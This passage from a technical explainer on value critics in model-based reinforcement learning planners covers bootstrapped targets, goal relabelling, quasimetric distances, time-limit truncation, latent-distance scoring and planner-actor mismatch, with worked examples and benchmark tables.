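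The planner's value is the hardest of the three to learn. It shifts whenever the critic changes, because the planner uses the critic, and measuring it from a new state means running a full search at every step until the episode ends. An actor is a single network that produces an action almost at once, so many systems learn the actor's value instead. For example, the critic in DreamerV3 (Hafner et al.) learns the distribution of returns under the current actor. Efroni and colleagues showed that a planner using the actor's exact value does at least as well as the actor. That value can still be too low for good states, so *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains the actor to imitate the planner.

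### Four targets for the same state

To train a critic, a program computes a target y for a state it has visited and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α (y − V(s_t)),

where the learning rate α sets the size of the move. A neural network makes the equivalent change to its weights. The common targets differ in how much recorded reward they use before they switch to the critic's own estimate, a switch known as bootstrapping.

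- One-step temporal difference (TD): y = r(g, s_t) + γ V(s_{t+1})
- n-step: y = r(g, s_t) + … + γ^{n−1} r(g, s_{t+n−1}) + γ^n V(s_{t+n})
- Monte Carlo: y = the discounted sum of all rewards up to the end of the episode
- λ-return: y_t = r(g, s_t) + γ [(1−λ) V(s_{t+1}) + λ y_{t+1}]

The n-step target is the planner's score formula applied to recorded states instead of simulated ones. The λ-return is a weighted average of all the n-step targets. It equals the one-step target at λ = 0 and the Monte Carlo target at λ = 1.

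Suppose the robot walks straight to its goal from 3 steps away and receives a reward of −1 per step. The critic gives −4, −3 and −2 for the states 3, 2 and 1 steps away. The true values are −2.71, −1.90 and −1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the estimate for the first state changes from −4 as follows.

| Target | y | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | −3.70 | −3.85 |
| Two-step | −3.52 | −3.76 |
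| λ-return, λ = 0.5 | −3.41 | −3.70 |
| Monte Carlo | −2.71 | −3.36 |

The one-step target barely improves the estimate, because it relies on the estimate for the next state, which is also wrong. With one-step targets, correct values spread backwards from the goal by about one state per pass through the data. Monte Carlo reaches the correct value fastest in this example, but only because the robot walked straight. If it had wandered and taken 10 steps from the same state, the Monte Carlo target would have been −6.51, and the estimate would have moved further from the correct value. Long targets reflect the behaviour that produced the data, so if the data came from an older or clumsier policy, the critic learns values that include that policy's detours.

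Bootstrapping is difficult because the critic's training target changes whenever the critic does. The usual remedy is to keep a second, slowly changing copy of the network. DreamerV3 pulls the critic's predictions towards those of such a copy. It also initialises the critic's output weights to zero, because a randomly initialised network can predict large values that delay learning. Hafner and colleagues train the critic mostly on λ-returns from imagined trajectories, but they add recorded trajectories, at 0.3 times the weight, to help where the reward is hard to predict.

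Early in training, a critic can misguide decisions because it has not yet learned from any returns. To avoid this, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, first train the critic on n-step returns from real experience while holding the actor and world model fixed. Their agent uses the critic to improve a policy in imagination, but a planner would have the same problem with an untrained critic.

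### Relabelling past trajectories with the goals they reached

An agent that must reach many different goals needs a critic V(s, g), which takes the goal as a second input. With sparse rewards, training the critic only on the goals the agent was pursuing works badly, because most early attempts fail and so contain no examples of reaching the goal. Hindsight relabelling creates such examples by treating a later state in a trajectory as if it had been the goal and recomputing the rewards. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and is in the corridor 12 steps later, its first state becomes an example of being 12 steps from the corridor. A trajectory of 100 states yields 4,950 pairs of a state and a later state that can serve as its goal.

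The choice of state-goal pairs affects what the critic learns. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the number of steps to the goal from a geometric distribution governed by γ, so the frequency of a goal matches its discounted chance of occurring. This gives the critic many examples of nearby goals but few of distant ones. RP1, the system in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, instead balances the pairs across the whole length of the episode. It also takes some goals from other episodes, because relabelling within an episode only pairs states with goals from the same recording.

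RP1's critic estimates the cost still to pay, so lower is better. If the chosen goal lies δ steps ahead, within the n steps that the target covers, the target is simply δ. Otherwise it is

y = (1 + γ + … + γ^{n−1}) + γ^n V(z_{t+n}, z_g),

where z denotes a latent state, z_g is the latent state of the goal, and V on the right is the slowly changing copy.

A recorded time between two states is only an upper limit on the shortest time. Suppose the data contain two routes between the same states, one of 9 steps and one of 15. Ordinary regression would estimate 12, the average. RP1 uses expectile regression, which penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates, so the critic approximates the best behaviour in the data. With weights of 0.97 and 0.03 and a squared penalty, the estimate would be 9.18. RP1's own penalty grows more slowly for large errors, so its figure would differ somewhat.

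This works if the 15-step route was a poor choice, but fails if the difference was luck. In the gamble from the last section, which has an even chance of taking 2 steps or 30, the same weights give an estimate of 2.84 steps, although the average is 16. In a random environment, such a critic ranks states by their best outcomes.

### Distances that depend on direction

With a cost of 1 per step, no discounting and deterministic dynamics, −V*(s, g) is the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g, as *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) notes. Call it d(s, g). It is never negative, it is zero when s = g, and it obeys the triangle inequality

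d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for any waypoint w, because walking to w and then on to g is one way of getting to g. A function with these properties is a quasimetric. An ordinary distance must also be the same in both directions, which travel often isn't. A robot might drop off a ledge in 1 step and need 20 to return by the ramp.

Distance between latent states is symmetric, so it can't represent the ledge. A metric residual network can. This is the architecture RP1 uses for its critic, and it computes

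d(z, z_g) = ‖u(z) − u(z_g)‖ + max_j max(0, v_j(z_g) − v_j(z)),

where u and v are vectors that a neural network computes from the latent state. The first term is an ordinary distance. The second counts only increases in v, so it can act like a charge for climbing. If the first term is 1 for the two ends of the ledge, and a single component v is 19 at the top and 0 at the bottom, going down costs 1 and going up costs 1 + 19 = 20.

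The triangle inequality also allows a different kind of training, called quasimetric reinforcement learning. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) summarises it as requiring each recorded transition to have length 1 and all other pairs of states to lie as far apart as possible. By the triangle inequality, two states joined by a recorded path of 9 steps can be at most 9 apart. Training therefore increases each distance until it equals the length of the shortest path in the data, even if the steps of that path come from different trajectories.

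Discounting preserves the triangle inequality, because the discounted cost grows ever more slowly with the number of steps. But an actor's own values may violate it. An actor might easily reach the door, and the goal from the door, yet get lost if told to go straight to the goal. A quasimetric network can't represent that, so it is better suited to estimating optimal values than to evaluating an actor. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) criticizes one multistep version more broadly, arguing that it reaches distant goals better but typically assumes more about the shape of the value function than one-step TD methods do, and can suffer when the assumption is wrong.

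### An episode cut short has not ended

An episode can stop because the task is over or because the experimenter's time limit has run out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, calls the first termination and the second truncation. After a termination there is no more reward to come, so the next state has value 0. After a truncation the agent could have gone on collecting reward, and the target has to include an estimate of it:

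y = r if the task ended, and y = r + γ V(s′) otherwise, including at a time limit.

If a program treats running out of time like reaching the goal, the step cost makes the error especially harmful. A state where time ran out gets a target of −1, the same as a state one step from the goal. A robot that gets stuck is likely to still be stuck when time runs out, so the false targets collect in the states where it gets stuck. In the example with the door and the wall, the robot at the wall has 15 steps left to walk and a true value of −7.94. Suppose a third of the recorded steps from that position were the last before a time limit. The average target there is then −5.63, even if the critic values the next state correctly. This is higher than the value of −6.13 at the end of the door plan, so the planner would choose the wall.

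Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the correct target on several tasks. With bootstrapping at the time limit, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of only 200. In a small grid world with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, the correction made learning much faster and nearly removed the harm done by a large store of old experience. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly on two simulated walkers that often reach the limit.

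This is now standard for methods that learn from stored experience, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It is still easy to get wrong in code. Training data often sit in one long buffer, where the entry after a truncated episode is the first state of the next one. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for computing such targets quickly, warns that the value stored there cannot be used as the continuation value. The program has to supply the value of the state where the episode was cut.

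When the task itself ends at a fixed time, the state should include the time remaining, because the same position is worth less with 5 steps left than with 500. When Pardo and colleagues gave a Hopper agent the time remaining and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. A planner that uses such a critic must give it the time that will remain at step H, which is H steps less than the agent has now.

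With relabelled goals, only reaching the chosen goal counts as termination, so the end of a recording is always a truncation. RP1 therefore shortens the n-step target near the end of an episode so that it bootstraps from the last recorded state.

### Accurate prediction doesn't make latent distance meaningful

Training the critic is worth the effort only if it ranks plans better than the distance in latent space between the last imagined state and the goal, which many current planners use as their score.

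*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that accurate prediction doesn't determine the distances between latent states. If a world model predicts perfectly, we can multiply every latent state by an invertible matrix A and keep the predictions perfect. The new encoder is A·E(s), and the new prediction function undoes A, applies the old prediction function, and applies A again. But the distances between states can change. For example, if one goal lies at (1, 0) from the current state and another at (0, 1), stretching the first axis tenfold puts the first goal ten times as far away as the second, and stretching the second axis does the reverse. The paper proves that some choice of A can make either goal the nearer one whenever the two displacements don't lie along one line, and that the ratio between the distances can be as large as one likes.

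A planner compares two end states with one goal rather than two goals with one state, but the same proof applies because distance is symmetric. Under the theorem, latent distance may still be good, but a low prediction error is no evidence that it is. Training often includes terms besides prediction error, and these may rule out a simple stretch.

The paper then tested both scores on TwoRoom, a simple navigation task where an agent sees an image of two rooms joined by a doorway and must reach a point that may be in the other room. It used two latent world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, and several search methods. The table shows results for the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. The table also includes Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose, and Cube, where a robot arm moves a block.

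| Task and distance to goal | World model | Success with latent distance | Success with learned critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| | PLDM | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| | PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Reacher, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| | PLDM | 96.7% | 75.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 58.0% | 77.7% |
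| | PLDM | 58.7% | 69.3% |

The critic helped most on long, indirect routes, but only with PLDM, one of the two world models. At 100 steps, it raised the success rates of two search methods other than CEM from 33.3 to 53.3 percent and from 42.0 to 53.0 percent, so all three methods succeeded about half the time. RP1's own planner, a network trained to improve plans, reached 94.0 percent in the same setting using the learned critic. The critic therefore contained enough information to solve most of these cases, but CEM failed to use it.

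The critic lowered the success rate on Reacher, where no wall is in the way and latent distance already ranked plans well. The drop was larger with a tighter tolerance, from 80.3 to 63.3 percent on LeWorldModel. A learned critic adds its own errors to the score, and near the goal, where good plans differ only slightly, small errors are enough to change their order. The Cube figures also need caution, because an arm that does nothing succeeds 45.3 percent of the time at that distance.

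### A better predictor that plans worse

LeWorldModel is small, with about 18 million parameters and 192 numbers per latent state. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt it from its published description and trained it on TwoRoom. Singh compared the original released model with two versions trained from scratch, one from before and one from after corrections to how the training program prepared images and actions. Singh measured one-step prediction error relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves.

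| Model | One-step error | Success at 25 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original authors' model | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

For goals 25 steps away, the models that predicted better also planned better. For goals 100 steps away, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. Given 50 actions, the two accurate models finished further from these distant goals, on average, than an agent acting at random.

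Context length is another possible explanation. The early version predicts from one past frame and the other two models predict from three, and with only three models Singh couldn't separate the effect of context length from that of accuracy. The distant goals also come from an unusual set of episodes. The recordings stop at 101 frames, so only the 6,056 of 10,000 episodes that ran out of time contain a goal 100 steps ahead, and the policy that collected the data had solved 91 of them.

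In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) looked for the cause and first ruled out prediction error. The planner simulates 25 steps of movement, and at that range the corrected model's error was 9 percent of the baseline's. At 75 steps it was 19 percent. Latent distance was the weak part. Singh compared it with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions in an arena roughly 192 units across.

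| True distance | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Latent distance hardly changes beyond about 80 units from the goal, and it falls beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal can therefore improve its score by moving further away. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed attempts ended further from the goal than they began.

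Across four models, including one more from the reproduction, those with a higher rank correlation between latent and true distance always succeeded more often at 100 steps. The correlations were 0.872, 0.846, 0.445 and 0.423, and the respective success rates were 80, 66, 26 and 14 percent. Singh also describes success as falling as prediction accuracy rises, but this fits less well because the most accurate model beat the original authors' model. The two models with good correlations also differed from the others in how they handled past frames, actions and images, so we can't tell from this comparison what made the other models' latent distances worse.

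### Replacing the score and nothing else

The latent states did contain the agent's position. A linear formula fitted to them recovered it almost exactly, with an R² of 0.992. Singh then scored plans by the straight-line distance between the decoded positions of the imagined state and the goal. A second score, which used no position data, came from a small network trained on pairs of frames from the same recording to estimate how many steps apart two latent states are. This network is effectively a critic, fitted by Monte Carlo regression on relabelled goals.

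Neither score required any change to the world model. The last two columns show success for goals 100 steps away.

| Score | Extra cost of crossing the wall | Corrected reproduction | Original authors' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned steps to goal | +24% | 98% | 34% |

The extra cost compares pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall with pairs equally far apart in the same room, using the corrected reproduction. Learned steps to goal correlated less closely with straight-line distance than the decoded positions did (0.82 against 0.99), but it was the only score that increased to account for the detour through the door. It also planned best on the corrected model, and still succeeded in 92 percent of attempts when given 50 actions instead of 150. It beat decoded position by only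 5 attempts out of 50, which is much weaker evidence than the gap between either score and latent distance.

On the original model, the order reversed. Singh attributes this to the small network having learned from encodings of real frames, whereas the planner applies it to imagined states. The network's error rose by only 3 percent on imagined states from the corrected reproduction, but by 74 percent on those from the original model, which predicts less accurately. A linear formula tends to lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

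The remedy is to train on imagined states as well, as Talvitie did for reward models. It cut the increase in error from 74 to 11 percent. But the 34 percent in the table was measured after this retraining, so either the mismatch isn't the whole explanation or the fairly small remaining error is enough to mislead the search.

These results come from one environment, with one training seed for each model and 50 attempts for each success rate. An experiment in the earlier reproduction shows how far such results can shift. Singh fixed the design and the list of episodes in advance, and matched goals in the same room with equally distant goals across the wall. The early model reached 79.1 percent of the goals in the same room and 40.0 percent of those across the wall, a difference very unlikely to be chance. After a correction to the scale of the actions, the gap shrank to 12.7 points. The corrected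 model showed no gap, but it reached so few goals of either kind that a real difference could have been hidden.

### What the recordings must contain

Similar results from another group support the main finding. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the time between recorded states and used it to score CEM's plans on TwoRoom. Averaged over three seeds, success rose from 7.0 to 96.7 percent with LeWorldModel and from 32.7 to 84.0 percent with PLDM. The PLDM result contrasts with RP1's, where a critic gave CEM no gain at 100 steps, but the evaluation cases and critic training differed between the two papers.

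Li and colleagues also traced the fault to the latent distance itself. The directions in latent space that encode position made up only 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the squared distance between the final state and the goal, so the other directions dominated the score. Scoring plans by the position directions alone raised success from 1.7 to 90.8 percent.

Their network, like Singh's, treats both directions of travel alike, because its label is the number of steps between two states regardless of which came first. That works for two rooms joined by an open door, but it would give the same estimate for the ledge and the ramp. The network also estimates how long the recorded behaviour took, which may be longer than the trip requires. In these recordings, elapsed time correlated closely with the length of the shortest path (rank correlation 0.88).

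The choice of training pairs mattered more than their number. The planner succeeded in 97.5 percent of cases when the pairs came from anywhere in an episode, but in 36.7 percent when the same number of pairs were all at most 50 steps apart, because the network had not been trained on distances as long as those it had to compare. The recordings' coverage also matters, because no training target can supply a connection missing from the data. In a separate test, success was 100 percent when the recordings covered the doorway well and 0 percent when they rarely did.

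Outside navigation, the gains were smaller. On PushT, where a disk pushes a T-shaped block, combining latent distance with a learned cost raised success from 40.0 to 52.7 percent for goals 50 steps away. On Cube, the learned cost raised success from 6.67 to at most 11.00 percent. The learned cost on PushT improved the ranking of plans much more than it improved success, and Li and colleagues cite rollout accuracy and contact handling as remaining obstacles.

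Some of the missing precision is lost in the encoder, and a critic that reads the latent state can't recover it. In a block-stacking task that requires the hand to be within 2 cm of its target, *Supervise What Decides Success* found that a linear readout from the latent state misplaced the hand by a median of 3.2 cm. Training the encoder to predict the hand position cut this error to 0.14 cm but didn't improve planning on its own. When the encoder was also trained to predict the block's position, success rose by 5 percentage points from 30.1 percent, with latent distance still as the score. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) also changes how the world model is trained, but adds the kind of information a critic would supply. The model also learns to predict whether one state can reach another within a given number of steps, and the planner uses that prediction together with latent distance.

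## Where the critic misleads at the horizon

A critic's error changes the planner's choice only if it differs between plans. Overestimating every state by 5 adds 5γ^H to every score and does not change the ranking. In the example with the door and the wall, both plans earn the same reward during the rollout, but the end state of the door plan is worth 1.82 more than that of the wall plan. The planner therefore chooses the wall plan if the critic's error favours its end state by more than 1.82, and the straight-line critic's error favoured it by 4.07. Such uneven errors have several causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

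### Planning without a critic

A planner without a critic ranks plans as if every end state had the same value. The ranking can be wrong when the states reachable at step H differ substantially in value, as they often do. For example, with γ = 0.9 and H = 3, a plan that earns a reward of 1 at step 1 and then gets stuck scores 0.9, while a plan that earns nothing during the rollout but leads to a reward of 10 at step 4 scores 0. Their true returns are 0.9 and 6.56. An agent that plans this way collects nearby rewards competently but never pursues distant ones.

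Sikchi and colleagues compared LOOP, their planner with a learned critic, to a version of the older planner PETS that searches over the same number of steps without a critic. PETS did poorly on simulated walking and object-handling tasks. In another test, a simulated radio-controlled car earned reward for driving round a small circle at a set speed. LOOP learned to drift, but PETS never did, because drifting requires looking further ahead than its rollouts reach. A variant of LOOP also performed poorly when its critic estimated the value of the old policies that had produced the recorded data.

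*Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) departs from the score formula by using the learned value at every waypoint of a vehicle's path, not just at the end. This guides the whole path, but the value of an early waypoint already includes the costs that follow it, so the sum counts some costs more than once.

### Overestimated end states

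Overestimation often starts in training. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value, which tends to be an overestimate. The critic's targets then include that estimate. A small error can grow because each target contains the estimate for the next state. If an extra 0.1 enters every target, the estimates settle 0.1/(1−γ) too high, which is 10 at γ = 0.99.

TD-MPC2 counters this with five critics. According to *Beyond Policy Alignment*, the method picks two at random for each training target and uses the lower estimate. When it scores plans, it uses the average of two. If the two estimates are 12 and 9, the target contains 9 and the score contains 10.5.

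When the critic overestimates the value of the state at the planning horizon, the plan's score stays well above the return the agent then collects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this error tends to correct itself because the agent visits the overestimated state, collects less than the critic predicted, and uses the new data to lower the estimate. Underestimation can last longer because the agent avoids the state and never records the reward it would have received there.

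### End states unlike the recorded ones

Training data constrain the critic's estimates only near states the agent has visited, but the planner uses estimates for many others. Before every action, TD-MPC2 normally simulates 512 candidate plans in each of six rounds, which requires 3,072 terminal values, while the action adds only one real state to the data. The critic outputs a value even for an unfamiliar state, with no indication that it is a guess. Training on imagined states, as in the last section, prepares the critic for inaccurate predictions, but it can't provide the outcomes of actions the agent has never tried.

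Training several critics from different random starting weights can help detect such guesses, because the critics should agree where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested this on Dog-Run, a simulated dog-running task. With a sampling planner, episodes with more disagreement between critics tended to have larger value errors (rank correlation 0.68) and lower returns (−0.88). These correlations compare whole episodes, but a planner needs disagreement to identify one bad end state among thousands of candidates, which is harder. Critics trained on the same data can also make the same mistake and agree on a wrong value.

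### After the goal or the environment changes

A planner can switch to a new reward function immediately, and a world model can sometimes adjust to a change after a few observations. The critic adapts more slowly because each of its estimates summarises a long future under the old conditions.

Suppose someone locks the door in the robot's building, and the only other route to the goal is much longer. The world model has learned that the door no longer opens, but the critic still gives the position in front of it a value of −3.44, as if the goal were still 4 steps away. Waiting there for three steps scores −5.22, while walking three steps back towards the other route scores −6.51, so the robot waits even though its model predicts every next step correctly. Each critic update lowers the estimate at the door a little, but the robot backs away only gradually because the estimates behind it are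 out of date too.

If only the goal has changed, a critic that takes the goal as an input can often cope. Another solution is to learn successor features, which *BeJEPA* (2026) describes as separating the prediction of behaviour from the calculation of reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of state features, r(g, s) = w_g · φ(s), then the value of a policy π is

V^π(s) = w_g · ψ^π(s),

where ψ^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of the features under π. Suppose that from the corridor a policy spends, on average, 3.0 discounted steps in the kitchen and 0.5 at the charging dock. With a reward of 1 per step at the goal, the corridor is worth 3.0 when the goal is the kitchen and 0.5 when it is the dock, without any retraining.

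The 0.5 is still the value of a policy that mostly goes to the kitchen. A policy that headed for the dock might earn far more, so the estimate can be exact for the kitchen policy and still too low to guide a plan. Successor features also don't help with the locked door, because ψ depends on how the environment works as well as on the policy.

### Planner-actor mismatch

In TD-MPC and similar systems, the planner chooses the actions in the real environment, but the critic learns the value of the actor. Sikchi and colleagues called the difference between the two actor divergence. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the critic's error into two parts:

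V̂ − V^planner = (V̂ − V^actor) + (V^actor − V^planner).

The first part is the critic's error in estimating the actor's value, and the second is the difference in value between the actor and the planner. The second part can reverse a ranking even if the first is zero. This happened in the last section's example of a narrow gap and an open corridor, where the second part was −3.02 at the gap and 0 in the corridor.

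The mismatch also makes the first part larger. The target for a recorded step is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the actor would take in the next state. Suppose the planner always turns right at s′ and the actor would turn left. The data then contain many outcomes of turning right and none of turning left, so the critic has to extrapolate to estimate Q(s′, left), and that estimate enters the targets of every state that leads to s′. If the actor controlled the robot, the data would include outcomes of turning left, and training on them could correct the estimate.

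*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a graph of six states, two of which end the task. The planner looks one step ahead and has access to all the rewards, but its value estimates for the two end states are wrong. From a start on the left, it always takes the best route and earns 10, so it never visits the other end state and the error there remains. From a start on the right, that error leads it to the worse end state.

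For example, ignoring discounting, a good end state might be worth 10 and a bad one 2, with the critic estimating the bad one at 12. When the agent starts from the left, the step towards the good end state also earns a known reward of 5, so the scores are 15 for the good end state and 12 for the bad one, and the planner chooses correctly. When it starts from the right, neither step earns a reward, so the scores are 10 and 12 and the planner chooses the bad end state. An agent that followed the critic alone would choose the bad end state from the left on its first attempt, receive 2 and correct the estimate before it started from the right.

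In the example, a single failure from the right would also correct the estimate, so the example shows a delay in learning rather than a permanent fault. Lin and colleagues argue that in practice the errors build up faster than the agent can correct them. They prove an upper bound on the performance gap between planner and actor that multiplies the gap from the previous round of training by (1+γ^H)/(1−γ^H), which is 66 at γ = 0.99 and H = 3. The bound therefore allows the gap to grow from round to round, but it is far too loose to show that the gap actually grows.

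### How large the errors are

Their measurements are stronger evidence. For trained TD-MPC2 agents, they compared the critic's estimate at the start of an episode with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the actor chose the actions. The first two tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite and the last two from HumanoidBench, where the agent controls a simulated humanoid with two dexterous hands.

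| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

The error is larger in the tasks with more complex actions, where an actor has more ways to differ from the planner. The number of action dimensions can't fully explain this, because the two humanoid tasks have the same number. Lin and colleagues measured the error at the start of episodes because errors accumulate there and are easier to see. On the running task, they also compared planning horizons over two million training steps. The error grew almost steadily with H = 1, while with H = 3 it grew faster at first and then slowed.

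The percentages are relative to the actor's return, which can be very low. In Spieler and Behnke's experiments, TD-MPC2 scored 136 on the running task with its planner and 8 with its actor alone. A critic that predicted 136 would overestimate the actor's return by 1,600 percent, even though it matched the planner's return exactly. The 2,159 percent is strong evidence that the critic fails to evaluate the actor, but it doesn't measure how far the critic's prediction is from the planner's return.

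The two errors can have opposite signs. If the actor would get a return of 50 from a state and the planner would get 80, an estimate of 70 is 20 too high for the actor and 10 too low for the planner. On Dog-Run, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end. The errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues had reported. Spieler and Behnke concluded that the cause may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

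They then tested whether critics' estimates are accurate for good behaviour. They had a stronger actor, trained by the method in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC), control the dog, and compared each critic's estimates with the returns that followed. A TD-MPC2 critic trained without planning gave every episode almost the same value, which was much too low. A critic trained with the planner underestimated returns by less and was quite accurate for episodes with lower returns. BMPC's own critic slightly overestimated returns overall but was accurate for the best episodes.

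The critic trained without planning had made only small errors in valuing its own actor. But its training data contained no good running, so it couldn't distinguish a good end state from a mediocre one. Letting the actor collect all the data would therefore remove the mismatch, but it would also remove the planner's data, which the critic needs to learn about good states.

### Keeping the search near the actor

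LOOP deals with the mismatch by restricting the planner. It draws its first candidate plans from a mixture of the actor's proposals and the previous plan shifted by one step. It then favours plans in proportion to

(probability under the mixture) × exp(score/η),

where a larger η keeps the search closer to its starting point. If the mixture gives one plan a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the unlikely plan must score about 4.6η higher to become equally likely. Repeating this step moves the search further away, so LOOP limits the number of rounds. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the restriction brought the planner's actions closer to the actor's, and LOOP learned poorly without it.

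The drawback is that a search near a weak actor mostly finds weak plans. Lin and colleagues argue that the restriction also reduces exploration. Spieler and Behnke's planner takes five action sequences from the actor and improves each with a single gradient step. It scored much lower than the usual sampling planner with a weak actor, but slightly higher with a stronger one. On eight DeepMind Control tasks, TD-MPC2's actor scored 367 alone, 433 with this planner and 657 with the sampling planner. With BMPC's stronger actor, the corresponding scores were 706, 725 and 711. Spieler and Behnke's planner also does much less computation, using only 15 world-model predictions per action instead of 9,216, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

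### Keeping the actor near the planner

*TD-M(PC)²* leaves the search alone and changes the actor. The agent stores the planner's distribution over actions, μ, with each recorded state. The actor then learns to maximise

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s).

The first term favours actions with high estimates, and the second keeps the actor's choices varied. The third penalises actions the planner would be unlikely to take, so the critic's targets depend less on actions missing from the data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. The penalty stays off until the estimated values pass a threshold, because copying a planner that has found nothing useful early in training can hinder the agent's learning.

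This reduced the overestimation on all four tasks in the table. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench but raised the average on the DeepMind Control tasks only slightly. The strength of the constraint hardly mattered. On two difficult tasks, reducing β from 1 to 0.05 gave similar results, as did a version whose actor only imitated the planner, without using the critic. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) found something similar with a related method, which scored 708, 721 and 716 on a simulated running dog with regularisation weights of 0.1, 1 and 9.

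BMPC relies entirely on imitation, and its critic learns from actions the actor takes inside the world model. Stored planner actions become outdated as the planner improves, and replanning for every training example would be very slow. BMPC therefore replans for 20 states at every tenth update, which covers 0.8 percent of the training examples and adds 10 to 20 percent to training time.

*Bootstrap Off-Policy with World Model* (Zhan et al., 2025) introduces BOOM, which combines imitation with value maximisation. Because the stored planner actions vary in quality, BOOM gives more weight to those with high estimated value. If the critic is wrong, this weighting can favour worse actions.

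*Beyond Policy Alignment* compared these methods on HumanoidBench. The table shows the average return, its spread across training runs, and the benchmark's target. The TD-MPC2 figures come from published results after two million steps, and the others from new runs of three million steps.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 196 ± 122 | 358 ± 152 | 596 ± 63 | 852 ± 8 | 700 |
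| slide | 210 ± 39 | 498 ± 18 | 858 ± 43 | 902 ± 24 | 700 |
| hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 165 ± 64 | 331 ± 45 | 199 ± 13 | 700 |
| balance-hard | 102 ± 17 | 104 ± 23 | 102 ± 11 | 98 ± 18 | 800 |

On run and slide, all three methods that align the actor with the planner beat TD-MPC2. On balance-hard, where the humanoid stands on a board over a moving pivot, none of them made a difference. Imitating the planner can't help much if it rarely finds good actions. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) notes that all three rely on the planner more heavily than TD-MPC2 does, so a flaw in the planner's score can also spread to the actor.

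### When the actor cannot copy the planner

Imitation may remove only part of the mismatch. Most of these actors choose actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If the planner avoids a post by steering to −1 in half of its searches and to +1 in the other half, the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 0, so the actor often drives into the post. The critic then learns a low value for approaching the post, although the planner always gets past it.

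Ye and Elsheikh replaced the normal distribution with a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise and can represent several peaks. They also stored up to two planner results per state. They then measured the critic's error relative to the planner's return on the humanoid running task, which is the error that matters for scoring plans.

| Method | 0.4 million steps | 1.2 million | 2 million |
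|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 82% | 55% | 76% |
| BOOM | 69% | 59% | 29% |
| DPMPC | 51% | 7% | 7% |

DPMPC also scored 12 percent higher than BOOM on average across seven humanoid tasks, with less than half of BOOM's training time. On Dog-Run, where BMPC's error had fallen to about 5 percent by the end of training, DPMPC's error was 1 percent.

The measured error includes both parts of the decomposition, and the three methods differ in more than the shape of the actor's distribution, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra peaks. Replacing only the diffusion model with a normal distribution lowered the return, most clearly on the humanoid task. That supports the explanation, but Ye and Elsheikh didn't report the value error for that version. They also left TD-M(PC)² out of the comparison.

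### Penalising disagreement between critics

Another approach leaves the critics unchanged and lowers a plan's score where they disagree. At each simulated step, Spieler and Behnke subtract 0.01 times the product of the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates. With BMPC as the base, this slightly improved their gradient planner in three of four tests. When they added the same penalty to the sampling planner of a trained TD-MPC2 agent, average performance fell on all three benchmarks, including from 761 to 166 on HumanoidBench.

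Nearly all of that drop came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The average score on the other seven tasks fell only from 150 to 133. With BMPC, the reaching score also fell, from 4,125 to 2,279, but the average on the other seven rose from 289 to 370.

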